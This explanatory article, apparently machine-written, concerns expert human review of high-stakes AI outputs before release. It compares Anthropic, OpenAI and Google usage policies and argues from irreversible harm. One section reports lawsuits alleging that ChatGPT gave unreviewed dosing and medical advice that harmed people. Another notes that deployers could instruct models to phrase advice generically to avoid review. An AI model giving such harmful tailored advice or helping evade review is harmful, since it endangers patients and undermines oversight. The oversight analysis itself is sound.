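# Expert human review of high-stakes AI outputs before release

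## What it means to hold an AI output for expert review

When an organisation holds an artificial intelligence (AI) output for expert review, it keeps the output back until a person with the right training has approved, changed or rejected it. An output is anything the system produces that someone may rely on or that takes effect, such as advice, a decision, a document, a message or an action. The practice concerns high-stakes outputs, those that could seriously harm someone's health, legal rights, money, livelihood or safety if they were wrong, such as a diagnosis, a refused insurance claim or a court filing. It has two main justifications. Some harm cannot be undone once an output has reached the person who relies on it, so errors must be found before release. An organisation whose output does harm can also defend itself better before a court or regulator if a qualified person checked that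 output first.

Suppose a patient writes to her clinic through its website. She started a new blood pressure tablet two weeks ago, feels dizzy when she stands up, and wants to know whether to halve the dose. An AI model drafts a reply from her message and medical record, telling her to take half a tablet a day until her next appointment. The clinic's software holds the draft and shows it to her doctor beside the message and the record. The doctor notices that the draft doesn't mention a second drug, prescribed by another clinic last month, that also lowers blood pressure. The doctor rewrites the reply to ask her to come in that afternoon and sends it, so the patient never sees the model's version.

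### The parts of a review gate

A review gate is the step between the model's draft and the patient's inbox. It has five parts: a trigger, a queue, a reviewer, a set of possible verdicts and a record.

The trigger determines which drafts are held for review. The clinic could hold every reply in a plain category, such as those that mention a medicine, and let messages about parking and opening hours go straight out. It could also use a score. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on who answers for the errors of language models, gives a clinical example in which software compares the claims in an answer with a medical guideline. The guideline supports three of the four claims, so the answer scores 0.75, which is below the threshold of 0.85, and it goes to a reviewer. The example also includes a check that needs no guideline, in which the software asks the model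 the same question ten times. The answers fall into groups of seven, two and one, and that much disagreement suggests that the model may be making things up. Repeated questioning misses an error that the model makes every time, and the comparison works only when a guideline covers the case. Someone also has to choose the threshold. A higher one sends more sound answers to review, while a lower one lets more errors through, and Chaturvedi and colleagues treat the choice as a matter of accountability as much as of engineering.

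Drafts held for review wait in a queue, which has to keep them by default until the doctor releases them. If the software sends any draft that the doctor hasn't opened within a day, the clinic has only delayed that draft, and it reaches the patient unreviewed. Holding drafts does mean that a dizzy patient has no answer while the doctor works through the queue.

The reviewer here is a doctor who can judge the advice and may overrule it. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which sets the rules for anyone who uses the company's Claude models, requires the reviewer of a high-risk recommendation to be a qualified person with the authority to change it. That authority has little practical effect unless the review screen lets the doctor at least approve, change and reject the advice. If the only button is "approve", a doctor who disagrees cannot record the disagreement.

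Finally, the clinic keeps a record of the model's draft, the version that went out, who decided and when, and preferably why. The clinic will want this record if the patient later faints and sues, as will anyone trying to find out why the draft ignored the second drug.

### Safeguards that resemble a gate

Automated filters are the closest thing to this kind of hold, because they too can stop an output before it reaches anyone. Anthropic runs what it calls real-time safeguards, which block or limit some of Claude's outputs. But software makes that decision, usually by looking for kinds of material that the lab does not want its model to produce. Advice to halve a dose of a common tablet contains no dangerous material but is wrong for this patient, and noticing that takes someone who understands her record. A filter can still trigger a gate if the clinic passes what the filter catches to a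 doctor.

A disclaimer adds a sentence to an output but doesn't stop its release. If the clinic had sent the draft with a line advising the patient to consult a professional, she would have received the wrong advice and had to check it herself. In October 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, barred the use of its services for tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional had appropriate involvement. The law firm Baker Donelson pointed out in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that users could still ask the tools legal and medical questions as before, and read the change as essentially an attempt to limit liability. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* took a similar view of such wording at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Brenda Leong, who heads the AI division of the law firm ZwillGen, argued in the article that users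 carry some responsibility for understanding what the machine is, saying "it's definitely not your lawyer, your doctor, or your financial adviser". That may be fair to the labs, but it leaves the advice unchecked. Telling people that AI had a part in the advice is a separate duty, which Anthropic imposes in addition to review.

Monitoring after release helps correct patterns of error. For example, someone at the clinic reads a sample of last month's replies, finds that the model recommends smaller doses too readily, and has its instructions corrected. This helps later patients, but those who received the sampled replies have already acted on them.

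The person affected by a decision has to start an appeal herself. She must know there was a decision, believe it was wrong and find the energy to contest it, and the decision often stands in the meantime. For example, OpenAI can withdraw a customer's access when it enforces its rules, and a customer who thinks this was a mistake can then appeal.

Approving a whole model for launch is different from reviewing a single output. A lab looks at what the model can do in general and decides whether it is safe enough to offer to anybody. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic (2026) describes as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks from advanced AI systems, applies at this level. A lab might reasonably launch a model that gets one dosage question in a thousand wrong, and a doctor who reviews its dosage answers before release is there to catch that error.

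### In the loop and on the loop

A "human in the loop" must act before the process can continue, while a "human on the loop" watches the system act by itself and can step in. The doctor in the example is in the loop, so a reply waits if the doctor is at lunch. If the clinic let the model send its own replies and gave the doctor a live feed with a stop button, the doctor would be on the loop, and replies would go out even during lunch.

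Anthropic explicitly requires a "human in the loop" for high-risk advice and decisions. For machinery that a model controls without a person approving each command, it requires something close to a human on the loop, though it doesn't use that phrase. A qualified person must be able to observe the equipment and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to the model, and limits on things like speed, force or dose must not depend on the model's output. Those extra conditions make sense because a person who is only watching may react too late. They don't apply if a qualified person checks the plan or code before the machine runs it, because that person is then in the loop. Watching suits a robot arm that can be stopped partway through a movement, but it is a poor safeguard for a message to a patient, who may read it within seconds.

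Neither phrase indicates much about the quality of the checking. Chaturvedi and colleagues, who drew on 122 studies, found that authors regularly invoke human oversight without stating who does the review, what evidence the reviewer has, and what power the reviewer has to overrule.

### How the labs' rules developed

OpenAI started by reviewing products. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) goes back to February 2021, when the company clarified that developers could not build tweet or Instagram post generators on its models. The company added detailed case-by-case requirements in March 2021. By November, the document listed uses that OpenAI would almost always approve and uses that it disallowed, and in March 2022 the company reorganised it under the title "App Review". Developers submitted an application and waited for an answer.

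From 25 October 2022, developers no longer had to wait for OpenAI's approval and could launch an application as soon as they submitted it, provided that it complied with the rules. The registration form under this arrangement asked for a description of about two sentences and a link to a screen recording of less than two minutes. On 9 November 2022 OpenAI dropped registration as well and turned to a mix of automated and manual monitoring for violations. OpenAI had once held applications for human approval, but nobody at the company was reading individual answers before customers received them. A two-minute demonstration could hardly have shown how an application would handle the dizzy patient.

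OpenAI replaced product review with rules about use. In February 2023 it merged its policies into one set and gave more specific guidance for industries it considered high-risk. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), dated 29 October, prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas without human review. The version in force since 20 November 2026 replaces "decisions" with "actions" and specifies that these include transactions and submissions. That wording fits software agents that move money or file forms by themselves. OpenAI also reworded the rule on licensed advice, which is now aimed at people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. It did not define "appropriate involvement", and its rule on high-stakes actions does not specify who the human reviewer should be.

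Anthropic's rules covered individual outputs from early on. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September 2023, applied to businesses that used its models to give consumers legal, medical or financial advice. A qualified professional in the field had to review any content for those consumers "prior to dissemination". The company offered no review option for some other high-stakes uses, prohibiting automated decisions about a person's creditworthiness, employability or eligibility for housing.

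Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), which took effect on 6 June, created a category of high-risk uses covering seven areas, including insurance, employment and housing, and automatically published journalism. *Updating our Usage Policy* (2024) explained that organisations were using Anthropic's products to help make decisions, some of which had significant consequences for individuals and called for specialised expertise. Loan approvals and hiring decisions, previously prohibited, moved into the new category and were allowed on the condition that a professional reviewed the output. The review now had to happen "prior to dissemination or finalization". The addition of "finalization" matters for decisions because a lender can refuse a loan in its own database days before the applicant hears of it. For other kinds of content in these areas, Anthropic strongly encouraged review but did not require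 it.

The next revision, described in Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025), limited the high-risk requirements to consumer-facing outputs from 15 September 2025, excluding dealings between businesses. The company called this a clarification, but in practice it meant that many business customers did not need expert review before releasing outputs.

The current text took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) presented most of the changes as clarifications and noted that Claude had taken on longer and more independent work over the preceding year. The changes to the review rules were more substantial. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, counted eleven named areas in place of the seven broad ones and observed that automatically published media content was no longer on the high-risk list. The review requirement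 no longer depends on whether the user is a consumer or a business, but on whether the output advises or decides about a particular individual. A qualified person must "meaningfully review" such output before the individual receives the advice or anyone carries out the decision. Certain decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, need no review where the law allows.

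Anthropic's requirement is now narrower than it was in 2024, but stricter where it applies. It no longer covers journalism or some favourable decisions, and the reviewer, who under the 2024 text had only to "review", now needs the authority to change the result.

### Who does the reviewing

The labs write these rules and their customers carry them out. Chaturvedi and colleagues distinguish four groups involved with a language model: providers, who make it; integrators, who build tools on top of it; deployers, who use it in an organisation; and overseers. In the example, a lab provides the model, a software company may have built the inbox tool, and the clinic is the deployer. The clinic employs the doctor, decides which drafts to hold for review, and sets aside the hours for reading them.

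OpenAI's *Business terms* make the customer solely responsible for evaluating outputs for accuracy, "including by utilizing human review as appropriate". Anthropic likewise places this duty on the users of its models, and holds the qualified person responsible for the final output. But its definition of a user includes developers, businesses and the end users of other firms' products, so a software company and the clinic using its product could both be covered. They would do well to settle in their contract which of them must provide the reviewing doctor.

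OpenAI still wants to approve some uses itself, such as national security work. Even then it approves a partner and a purpose, on stated conditions, not each output. Labs are badly placed to do more. Anthropic can warn, restrict or cut off a customer it suspects of breaking the rules, which Rijo noted is a lower bar than before, since the previous version referred to violations the company had learned of. But only the clinic can see whether a doctor spends ten minutes on the model's draft or none, because the draft leaves the lab's servers in the same form either way.

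## Which outputs count as high-stakes

Before a doctor can review drafts, the clinic needs a rule for which ones its software should hold. The rule must hold a reply about a dizzy patient's tablets but not one about parking, and "hold anything high-stakes" is too vague to help whoever configures the inbox. People who write such rules look at five features of an output: its field, its effect on a person, whether it is tailored to that person, whether someone will rely on it, and whether it goes against the person's interest. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google combine these features differently in their usage policies, so an output that needs a reviewer under one lab's policy may not need one under another's.

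### Five tests

A field-based test classifies an output as high-stakes if it concerns medicine, law, credit or another listed subject. Software can apply this test easily because it can recognise, for example, a message that names a medicine. However, the test sends too many outputs to review, since it flags a leaflet on how blood pressure tablets work as well as a change of dose. It also misses serious outputs in fields that nobody thought to list.

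Under a test based on effect, an output counts as high-stakes if an error in it could seriously harm someone, whatever the subject. This test is closer to the purpose of review, but somebody has to predict the harm before release. The draft that told the patient to halve her dose looked mild, but it was dangerous because of a second drug it didn't mention. A model that overlooked that drug would probably have rated its own draft as low-risk too.

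The reply differs from the leaflet because it is tailored to the reader. Someone who reads a leaflet still has to work out whether it fits her case, and may call a doctor at that point. When a reply is written from her own record, that step has already been done for her.

Whether anyone relies on an output depends on what its reader does with it after release. If a tutor asks a model to work out a dose for an invented patient, nobody will take that dose. But the deployer often can't know what a reader will do, so Anthropic treats possible reliance as enough and requires review of high-risk advice before it reaches "an individual who might rely on it".

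A test by direction holds refusals for expert review and releases approvals without it. This works for decisions with clear outcomes, such as whether an insurer pays or rejects a claim. It is nearly useless for advice, because telling a patient to halve her dose helps or harms her depending on whether the advice is correct.

### The three labs' current rules

Anthropic identifies high-stakes outputs first by field, listing eleven areas: legal, medical, finance, credit, insurance, housing, employment, education and credentials, healthcare access, public benefits and services, and legal status and adjudication. It then names particular acts within each area. The medical entry includes diagnosing a condition, changing a dose and interpreting someone's test results to advise on treatment. The finance entry includes giving a personalised recommendation to buy a specific investment and preparing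 a tax return for someone to sign. The education entry includes grading an exam that determines admission or graduation, but excludes multiple-choice tests.

The list has no minimum size of harm. Changing a worker's shift is on it, and so is dismissing the worker.

Anthropic then exempts several kinds of work. Deployers need no reviewer for general information, wellness content on topics such as sleep and exercise, or explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given. The requirement also excludes internal drafting, research and summaries, unless they are the final recommendation. It doesn't apply to business operations that don't advise or decide about a specific individual, or to the use of a fixed rule or formula where the model exercises no judgment about the person. A lender could therefore have Claude apply a fixed income limit to loan applications without review, even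 though some applicants would be refused, because people chose the limit. Anthropic prohibits using its models to make or suggest decisions to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence someone, even with a reviewer, so the eleven areas don't include them. It has separate rules for physical equipment.

Anthropic describes most of this as clarification. But Cornelißen (2026) warned in *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a German guide for product teams, that a customer or a company's own lawyers can now hold a team to terms that used to be implicit.

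One of OpenAI's two relevant rules prohibits automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It applies to any step, including decisions and transactions, that would "materially affect" someone's safety, rights, use of essential services or "other consequential interests". Of the twelve areas OpenAI gives as examples, nine roughly match subjects on Anthropic's list: medicine, law, insurance, finance and credit, jobs, housing, education, government services and migration. The other three are critical infrastructure, the safety components of products, and a single area covering national security, policing and intelligence.

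The list begins with "such as," so a company can't assume that a field is exempt because OpenAI left it out. The 2025 version listed the areas right after the phrase "high-stakes decisions in sensitive areas," without describing the effect that makes a decision high-stakes. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) presents the new wording as a clarification. OpenAI's *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) had already told users not to automate stock trading or other investment transactions with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on websites. The general policy now names transactions too, but it allows a company to automate high-stakes ones if a human reviews them.

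OpenAI's other rule concerns tailored advice that requires a licence. On a strict reading of the 2025 wording, which Baker Donelson quoted, a patient who asked ChatGPT about her own medication without involving a professional broke the rule. The current version covers only "building or offering AI tools that provide others with tailored advice" of this kind. OpenAI also forbids implying that the AI holds professional credentials.

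The new wording allows what the patient does, but it may also allow something the old wording prohibited. Suppose an unlicensed consultant asks ChatGPT what a client should do about a lawsuit and emails the client the answer. The consultant is passing on tailored legal advice but has not built or offered a tool. The advice rule therefore no longer clearly applies, though OpenAI's rule on high-stakes actions and the local law on who may practise as a lawyer still might.

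Google's rule is the narrowest. The *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (version of 17 December 2024) prohibits automated decisions only if they are in a high-risk field, have a "material detrimental impact on individual rights" and are made "without human supervision". Its examples of high-risk fields are employment, healthcare, finance, legal matters, housing, insurance and social welfare. "Supervision" is also looser than "review", and a person who watches a stream of decisions and can step in might satisfy it. The policy has no rule on tailored advice. The nearest one prohibits misleading claims of expertise, in areas such as health or law, that are intended to deceive. Google may also make exceptions where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harm.

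| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field | Eleven areas, with named acts in each | Twelve areas, as examples | Seven domains, as examples |
| Effect | No minimum | Must "materially affect" a person's interests | "Material detrimental impact on individual rights" |
| Tailoring | General information is exempt | Separate rule for tools that give others licensed advice | No rule |
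| Reliance | Applies to advice that someone "might rely on" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Direction | Both, with four favourable exceptions | Both | Detrimental only |
| Human role | Meaningful review by a qualified person | Human review; for licensed advice, "appropriate involvement" of a licensed professional | Human supervision |

The rules differ widely on the draft to the dizzy patient. If the clinic uses Claude, a qualified person must review the draft because it adjusts a dose. If it uses an OpenAI model, a licensed professional must be involved in some way because the inbox tool gives patients tailored medical advice. Under Google's policy, the draft is advice, not a decision, so the rule on automated decisions doesn't require the clinic to hold it. Statutes such as the EU's AI Act have their own categories, which bind the clinic whichever model it uses.

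### General information and tailored advice

A tenant asks a housing charity's chatbot how much notice a landlord must give before ending a tenancy, and the chatbot explains the statute. She then describes her rent arrears and the letter she received, and asks whether she should fight the eviction. Under Anthropic's policy, the explanation is general information, but an answer to her second question is advice "on what to do in a specific legal matter". If the chatbot then writes her defence for the court, it is preparing a legal document for her to file, which the policy also lists.

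The hard cases fall between these. Suppose the tenant writes, "My landlord gave me twenty days. Is that allowed?" and the chatbot replies that the law requires thirty. The reply doesn't mention her, so a deployer could call it an explanation of the law. But it answers her question, and she may stop packing because of it. To avoid paying for reviewers, a deployer could instruct its model to phrase everything in general terms, and the tenant would rely on the replies just as much.

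Anthropic's exemption applies only when the model explains the law "without applying it to the individual's circumstances", so the wording of the reply matters less than how the model arrived at it. A workable check is whether the reply would have changed if the tenant had given different facts. If the chatbot said thirty days because she mentioned living there for two years, and would have given a newer tenant a different answer, it applied the law to her circumstances. An answer that would be the same for everyone is closer to a general explanation of the law. This check is harder to evade than a ban on the word "you", though it doesn't settle every case.

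The exemption for explaining professional advice has a similar limit. A patient can paste in a radiologist's report and ask what "nodule" means. If she then asks whether she can skip the follow-up scan, any useful answer is new medical advice, for which Anthropic expressly requires review. Conversations often move from explanation to new advice within a couple of messages, so software that classifies a conversation by its opening question will miss the change.

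OpenAI's advice rule applies only where giving the advice requires a licence, so the same tax assistant might need a professional in one country and not in another. Anthropic treats advice on a person's own taxes as high-risk everywhere and uses licensing only to define who may review it. Anthropic's rule is easier for a company with customers in many countries to apply, but it may require a reviewer in places where the law would let anyone give the advice.

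### Paying, refusing and partly paying a claim

A homeowner claims $10,000 from her insurer for storm damage. If the insurer's model recommends refusing the claim, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all require some human involvement, assuming that the loss is material and that her right to payment is an "individual right" in Google's sense. If the model recommends paying the claim in full, Anthropic waives review, and Google's rule doesn't apply because the decision does her no harm. OpenAI's rule has no exception for favorable decisions, so on a plain reading it still requires human review, because paying the claim is a transaction that materially affects her interests.

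Suppose instead that the model recommends $8,000. Anthropic does not count a reduced amount, a partial approval or an approval with conditions as "wholly favorable", so a qualified person must review the recommendation. Google doesn't specify what to measure the detriment against, so the recommendation could be seen as a gain of $8,000 over receiving nothing or a loss of $2,000 from her claim.

Some claimants don't ask for a specific sum. If the homeowner sends photographs and the model values the damage at $8,000, the insurer can pay that amount and call it payment "in full". If a careful assessor would have valued the damage at $10,000, she is $2,000 worse off. An insurer that treated every valuation by its own model as full payment would be using the waiver to avoid review of the judgment that matters to her. The waiver is easier to justify when the payment matches the sum the claimant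 asked for or the policy's maximum.

Where the law permits, Anthropic waives review for decisions to pay an insurance claim, approve coverage of care that a clinician has ordered, grant eligibility for a healthcare service or programme, or grant or continue a public benefit or service. The waiver doesn't extend to loans, jobs, tenancies, university places, professional licences or immigration status, and the policy gives no reason for the difference. One plausible reason is that approval in those areas can itself do harm. A borrower may be unable to repay, a flat that goes to one applicant is lost to another, and an unfit surgeon with a licence is a danger to patients.

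The first argument for the waiver is that it avoids delay. The homeowner with a hole in her roof gains nothing by waiting for a review if the insurer is going to pay anyway. Where a clinician has ordered the care, a qualified person has already judged that the patient needs it. The waiver also frees reviewers' time. Suppose an insurer handles 1,000 claims a day and the model recommends full payment for 800 of them. At five minutes a claim, reviewing everything takes about 83 hours. In the same time, reviewers could spend 25 minutes on each of the other 200 claims. And since refusals would then cost more to process than payments, the insurer would have a small incentive to pay.

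However, wrongful approvals also harm people. Other policyholders pay for bad claims through their premiums, and taxpayers pay for benefits granted in error. A fraudster who learns that no human reviews the payments can write claims that the model is likely to approve. The person approved may also suffer, for example if a benefits office discovers its mistake a year later and asks a family to return money they have already spent.

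How much weight this deserves depends on who bears the loss. An insurer that overpays loses its own money first, so it has good reason to check a sample of payments, and the waiver doesn't stop it from reviewing all of them. Anthropic describes its high-risk requirements as meant to protect individuals, and an insurer's own losses reasonably fall outside that purpose.

The objection is stronger where places are scarce. If a rehabilitation programme has forty places and the model wrongly admits someone, another individual patient has to wait. Anthropic still requires review of triage and waiting-list priority, which covers part of this problem, but it waives review for granting eligibility for the programme. The waiver can also lead to unequal treatment even if every final decision is correct. If a model approves claims from one neighbourhood more readily than sound claims from another, people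 in the second neighbourhood wait for a reviewer while people in the first are paid at once. An organisation that uses the waiver should therefore compare waiting times between groups as well as error rates.

### Summaries, news reports and small errors

An immigration officer has a 400-page asylum file and reads a two-page summary written by a model. The summary leaves out a medical report that supports the applicant's account, and the officer refuses the application in good faith. Anthropic's list includes recommendations on asylum status, but its exception for internal summaries would normally exempt this one. OpenAI's and Google's rules concern automated steps, and here a person makes the decision. None of the three labs clearly requires anyone to check the summary, even though it determined the outcome of the case.

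In some areas, Anthropic's list also covers outputs produced before the final decision, such as credit scores used in loan decisions and rankings of job candidates. A summary of a job application that ends with "strong candidate" probably counts as screening, but one that gives the same facts in a flattering order probably doesn't, though it may influence the hiring manager just as much.

Checking a summary properly means reading the file it summarizes, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. A deployer can't do that for every internal document. It could reasonably treat a summary as high-stakes when the person making a decision about someone will read only the summary, and skip expert review when that person also works from the file.

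News about a named person fits none of Anthropic's eleven areas. A local news site might use a model to turn court records into short reports and publish them automatically. If a report names a witness in a fraud trial as the defendant and her employer sees it, she could lose her job. The report is neither advice nor a decision about her, but that possible effect clearly makes it high-stakes.

Anthropic's removal of automated publishing from its high-risk list may have changed less for such a report than Rijo suggested in describing it as an end to required human review. Even in 2024, Anthropic only encouraged review of content that gave no advice and decided nothing about anyone, which describes most plain news reports. The remaining rules prohibit certain results. Anthropic forbids users to create misleading information about a person, and OpenAI forbids defamation. A well-meaning editor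 who never looks at the reports won't notice a breach until the witness complains. OpenAI's phrase "other consequential interests" might cover reputation, but publishing is not among its example areas. A news organisation that wants to stop this kind of error has to write its own rule, perhaps one that holds for review any report linking a named private person to a crime.

The labs' tests can also miss small errors that add up, because they look at one output or one decision at a time. If a shop's chatbot tells two million customers that their refund is three dollars less than it should be, they lose $6 million in total, though no single customer's loss is "material". Review before release is a poor remedy for such errors, because a reviewer looking at a single reply has little reason to stop over three dollars. Someone who studies a sample of replies after release may see the pattern.

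Small errors can add up when they fall on the same person. Scheduling software that trims twenty minutes from a worker's hours every week costs that worker more than seventeen hours of pay in a year. Anthropic's list includes any change to shifts, hours or pay, so each cut needs review if the model used judgment in making it. If a rule required review only for material effects, every cut could go unreviewed unless the deployer added up the effect on each worker over time. Anthropic's approach catches these cuts, but it also requires a manager to review thousands of shift changes that harm no one.

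### Advice from the labs' own chatbots

The clinic must have a doctor review the model's answer before the patient sees it. The same patient can ask ChatGPT or Claude her question at home and get an unreviewed answer within seconds. If advice about her dose is dangerous enough to need review at the clinic, it is hard to see why it should be safe without review at home, where the chatbot may not have her medical record.

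Several plaintiffs have made similar complaints against OpenAI. *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a suit by the family of a woman who had taken epilepsy medication. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* covers a suit that accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* covers another, which alleges that ChatGPT broke California law by advising a man on mental health treatment. These are allegations, but they concern the kind of output that OpenAI tells its customers not to provide without involving a professional.

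OpenAI says that ChatGPT informs people and doesn't replace professionals. When users took the October 2025 policy to mean that the chatbot would stop answering medical and legal questions, Karan Singhal, who leads the company's work on health AI, denied it. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT will still offer medical and legal advice* quoted Singhal as saying that "model behavior remains unchanged" and that ChatGPT would go on helping people understand legal and health information. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News that nobody should use ChatGPT as a substitute for medical care, diagnosis or treatment, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI faces lawsuit alleging ChatGPT provided inaccurate medical advice*. Pusateri said that people already search the internet about their health, and that AI can help them find clearer answers and prepare to talk to a doctor. Pusateri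 also argued that blaming chatbots alone for mishaps "risks getting in the way of people accessing powerful new tools".

That answer works for a question about what a drug does, but much less well for "should I halve my dose?", because a reply that takes her age, symptoms and other tablets into account is tailored advice whatever the company calls it. An answer based on someone's own blood tests is also hard to describe as general information, and OpenAI has made such replies easier to produce. CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* reported that the company had announced a dedicated part of ChatGPT where users can share their records.

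Under OpenAI's new advice rule, a start-up that builds a dosage assistant on an OpenAI model must involve a licensed professional, because it is offering others a tool for tailored medical advice. ChatGPT can fit the same description, but the policy governs users of OpenAI's services, not OpenAI itself. Brenda Leong told Bloomberg Government that the 2025 terms were meant to "overtly shift as much responsibility to the user" as possible. The 2026 wording moves some of that responsibility from the person asking for advice to the company that builds a tool on OpenAI's models.

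Anthropic applies its high-risk requirements to anyone who uses its products to make a high-risk recommendation. Its definition of users includes individuals on the Claude app, with no exemption for people who ask about themselves. Taken literally, the requirements would make the patient find a doctor to review Claude's answer before she saw it, which she cannot do. The review requirement makes sense only for someone who passes the output on to another person or makes a decision about that person. Anthropic could remove the confusion by saying so, as OpenAI now does for its advice rule.

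It is reasonable to treat the two situations differently. The patient at home chose to ask a machine and can ignore the answer. A reply from her clinic carries the clinic's authority, and she has good reason to trust it. Someone whose application for a flat is refused did not choose to involve a machine. The labs' position holds up fairly well for decisions, since ChatGPT and Claude affect who gets a flat only when a landlord uses them to decide. Pusateri's point about access is also a good one. If every health question had to wait for a doctor, many people would get no answer or would go back to a search engine.

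But the access argument applies equally to a charity that puts a free symptom checker on the same model, knows that its users can't afford a doctor, and tells them plainly that they are talking to a machine. OpenAI requires that charity to involve a licensed professional if its tool gives advice that needs a licence. A lab might reply that it trains and monitors its own chatbot, whereas a builder can add instructions that make the model sound more certain than it should. That difference in control could justify stricter rules for builders who change how the model behaves, but OpenAI's rule applies to the charity whether or not it changes anything.

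## The argument from irreversible harm

The simplest reason for experts to review AI outputs before release is to prevent irreversible harm, meaning harm that nobody can undo or reasonably compensate for afterward. For example, a doctor at a clinic checks a model's reply to a dizzy patient before it is sent, because a correction won't help her once she has fainted on the stairs and broken her hip. This reason is much stronger for some outputs than for others.

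### What makes harm irreversible

A court can order a clinic to pay damages for a hip injury, but the patient may never walk as well as she did before. If a bank's model wrongly charges a customer $200, by contrast, the bank can refund the money with interest, and the customer has lost little more than an hour on the phone. Deciding whether a harm can be reversed "at any acceptable cost" requires judgement. A reasonable test is whether the injured person would feel that a realistic remedy had put her back where she was.

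Severe harm can be reversible. Suppose an insurer refuses to pay a family's $60,000 hospital bill because of a model's error. The family spends months dealing with debt collectors before the insurer admits the mistake, pays the bill and clears the debt from their records. Those months were terrible for the family, but the correction undoes most of the damage.

Some harm is costly to repair but still reversible. If a pension fund's model prints the wrong tax code on 300,000 statements, the fund might spend $1 million on new ones, but its members end up no worse off. Harm can also be hard to detect but reversible. If a model underpays one pensioner by $12 a month, the error could go unnoticed for ten years, and the fund could then repay the $1,440 with interest in a day.

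A harm can be irreversible even if it is noticed quickly and isn't expensive. If an office assistant built on a model emails an employee's private diagnosis to her whole team, everyone notices within minutes and nobody faces a large bill, but her colleagues can't forget what they read.

A reversible harm can also become irreversible if it isn't corrected in time. If the insurer's model had denied coverage before an operation, the patient might have postponed it while she appealed, and her tumour might have grown too large to remove. The insurer could reverse the denial at any time, but this would help her only if it happened while the tumour was still operable. Whoever decides which outputs to hold for review therefore has to consider what a person will do or lose before an error can be corrected.

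### The premises

The argument for holding such outputs has four premises:

1. Some wrong outputs do harm that no later correction can repair.
2. A check before release can prevent part of that harm.
3. The delay costs less than the harm that the check prevents.
4. No cheaper safeguard does as well.

If a class of outputs meets all of these conditions, the deployer should hold it for review. Replies about medicines may meet them while replies about parking may not, so the argument can't justify reviewing everything.

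All four depend on facts. It is hard to deny that some errors are irreversible, but judging how much they matter requires counting them. Whether a check prevents harm depends on the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that reviewers notice and correct, which researchers have measured in experiments. Comparing the delay with the harm also takes a value judgement, because the two often fall on different people. A thousand patients may each wait an afternoon so that one of them avoids a fall and a broken hip, and no measurement can settle whether preventing that injury justifies the wait.

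Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) counts irreversible actions, but only those that AI agents take through software. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls, the single steps in which an agent runs code, sends a message or uses another program. Claude classified the calls because privacy constraints kept staff from inspecting them by hand. It judged only 0.8% of them, about 8,000, to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A human appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of all calls, but the two figures don't show how many of the irreversible actions a person had approved.

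The share is low partly because it counts individual steps rather than whole tasks. If an agent makes forty-nine calls to look into a customer's complaint and a fiftieth to email the answer, only 2% of its calls are irreversible, even though it takes an irreversible action on every complaint. Anthropic acknowledges that its sample gives extra weight to work with many steps, such as software engineering, which accounts for nearly half of the calls. The count also leaves out advice, such as a chatbot telling someone to halve her dose, because giving advice involves no tool call.

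However, an email that nobody can unsend usually does no harm, and when it does, an apology can often repair the harm. So 0.8% is not an estimate of how often agents do irreversible harm. It does suggest that requiring approval only for irreversible steps could require little human review, since at that rate an agent that takes 1,000 steps a day would stop for approval about eight times.

### The value of waiting

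In the 1970s, economists worked out why a choice that can't be undone deserves extra caution. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the French economist Claude Henry, separately that year, studied decisions such as whether to develop wild land. A planner who waits can still build next year, but can't restore the land after building on it, even if people later come to prize it. Waiting therefore has a value that a simple comparison of expected costs and benefits leaves out.

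In economics, quasi-option value is the value of the information gained by delaying a commitment to an irreversible action, according to the OECD, an intergovernmental body that advises its member countries on policy. It exists only if the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and the decision-maker can learn something by waiting.

The clinic's draft meets these conditions. Suppose that 95% of drafts like it are sound and 5% are dangerously wrong. A sound reply gains the patient 100 points, a wrong one loses her 1,000, and waiting for the doctor loses her 10. Suppose also that the doctor stops every wrong draft and lets every sound one through.

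| Choice | If the draft is sound (95%) | If the draft is wrong (5%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −1,000 | 45 |
| Hold, and the doctor checks | 90 | −10 | 85 |
| Hold, and nobody checks | 90 | −1,010 | 35 |
| Release now, if a wrong reply can be withdrawn in time | 100 | −60 | 92 |

Holding the draft for the doctor is 40 points better than releasing it at once. The quasi-option value, the difference between waiting with a check and waiting without one, is 50 points, but the patient loses 10 points to the delay. The wait is justified in this example because the error is permanent. If the clinic could withdraw a wrong reply before it did more than 60 points of damage, releasing at once would be better, even if the model's error rate stayed the same.

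The doctor doesn't have to be perfect for holding the draft to be better. If she catches half of the wrong drafts, holding is worth 60 points, compared with 45 for releasing without review. If she catches only one in five, holding has no advantage. Even with a perfect doctor, it has no advantage if the delay subtracts 50 points instead of 10, as it might if the patient were in severe pain.

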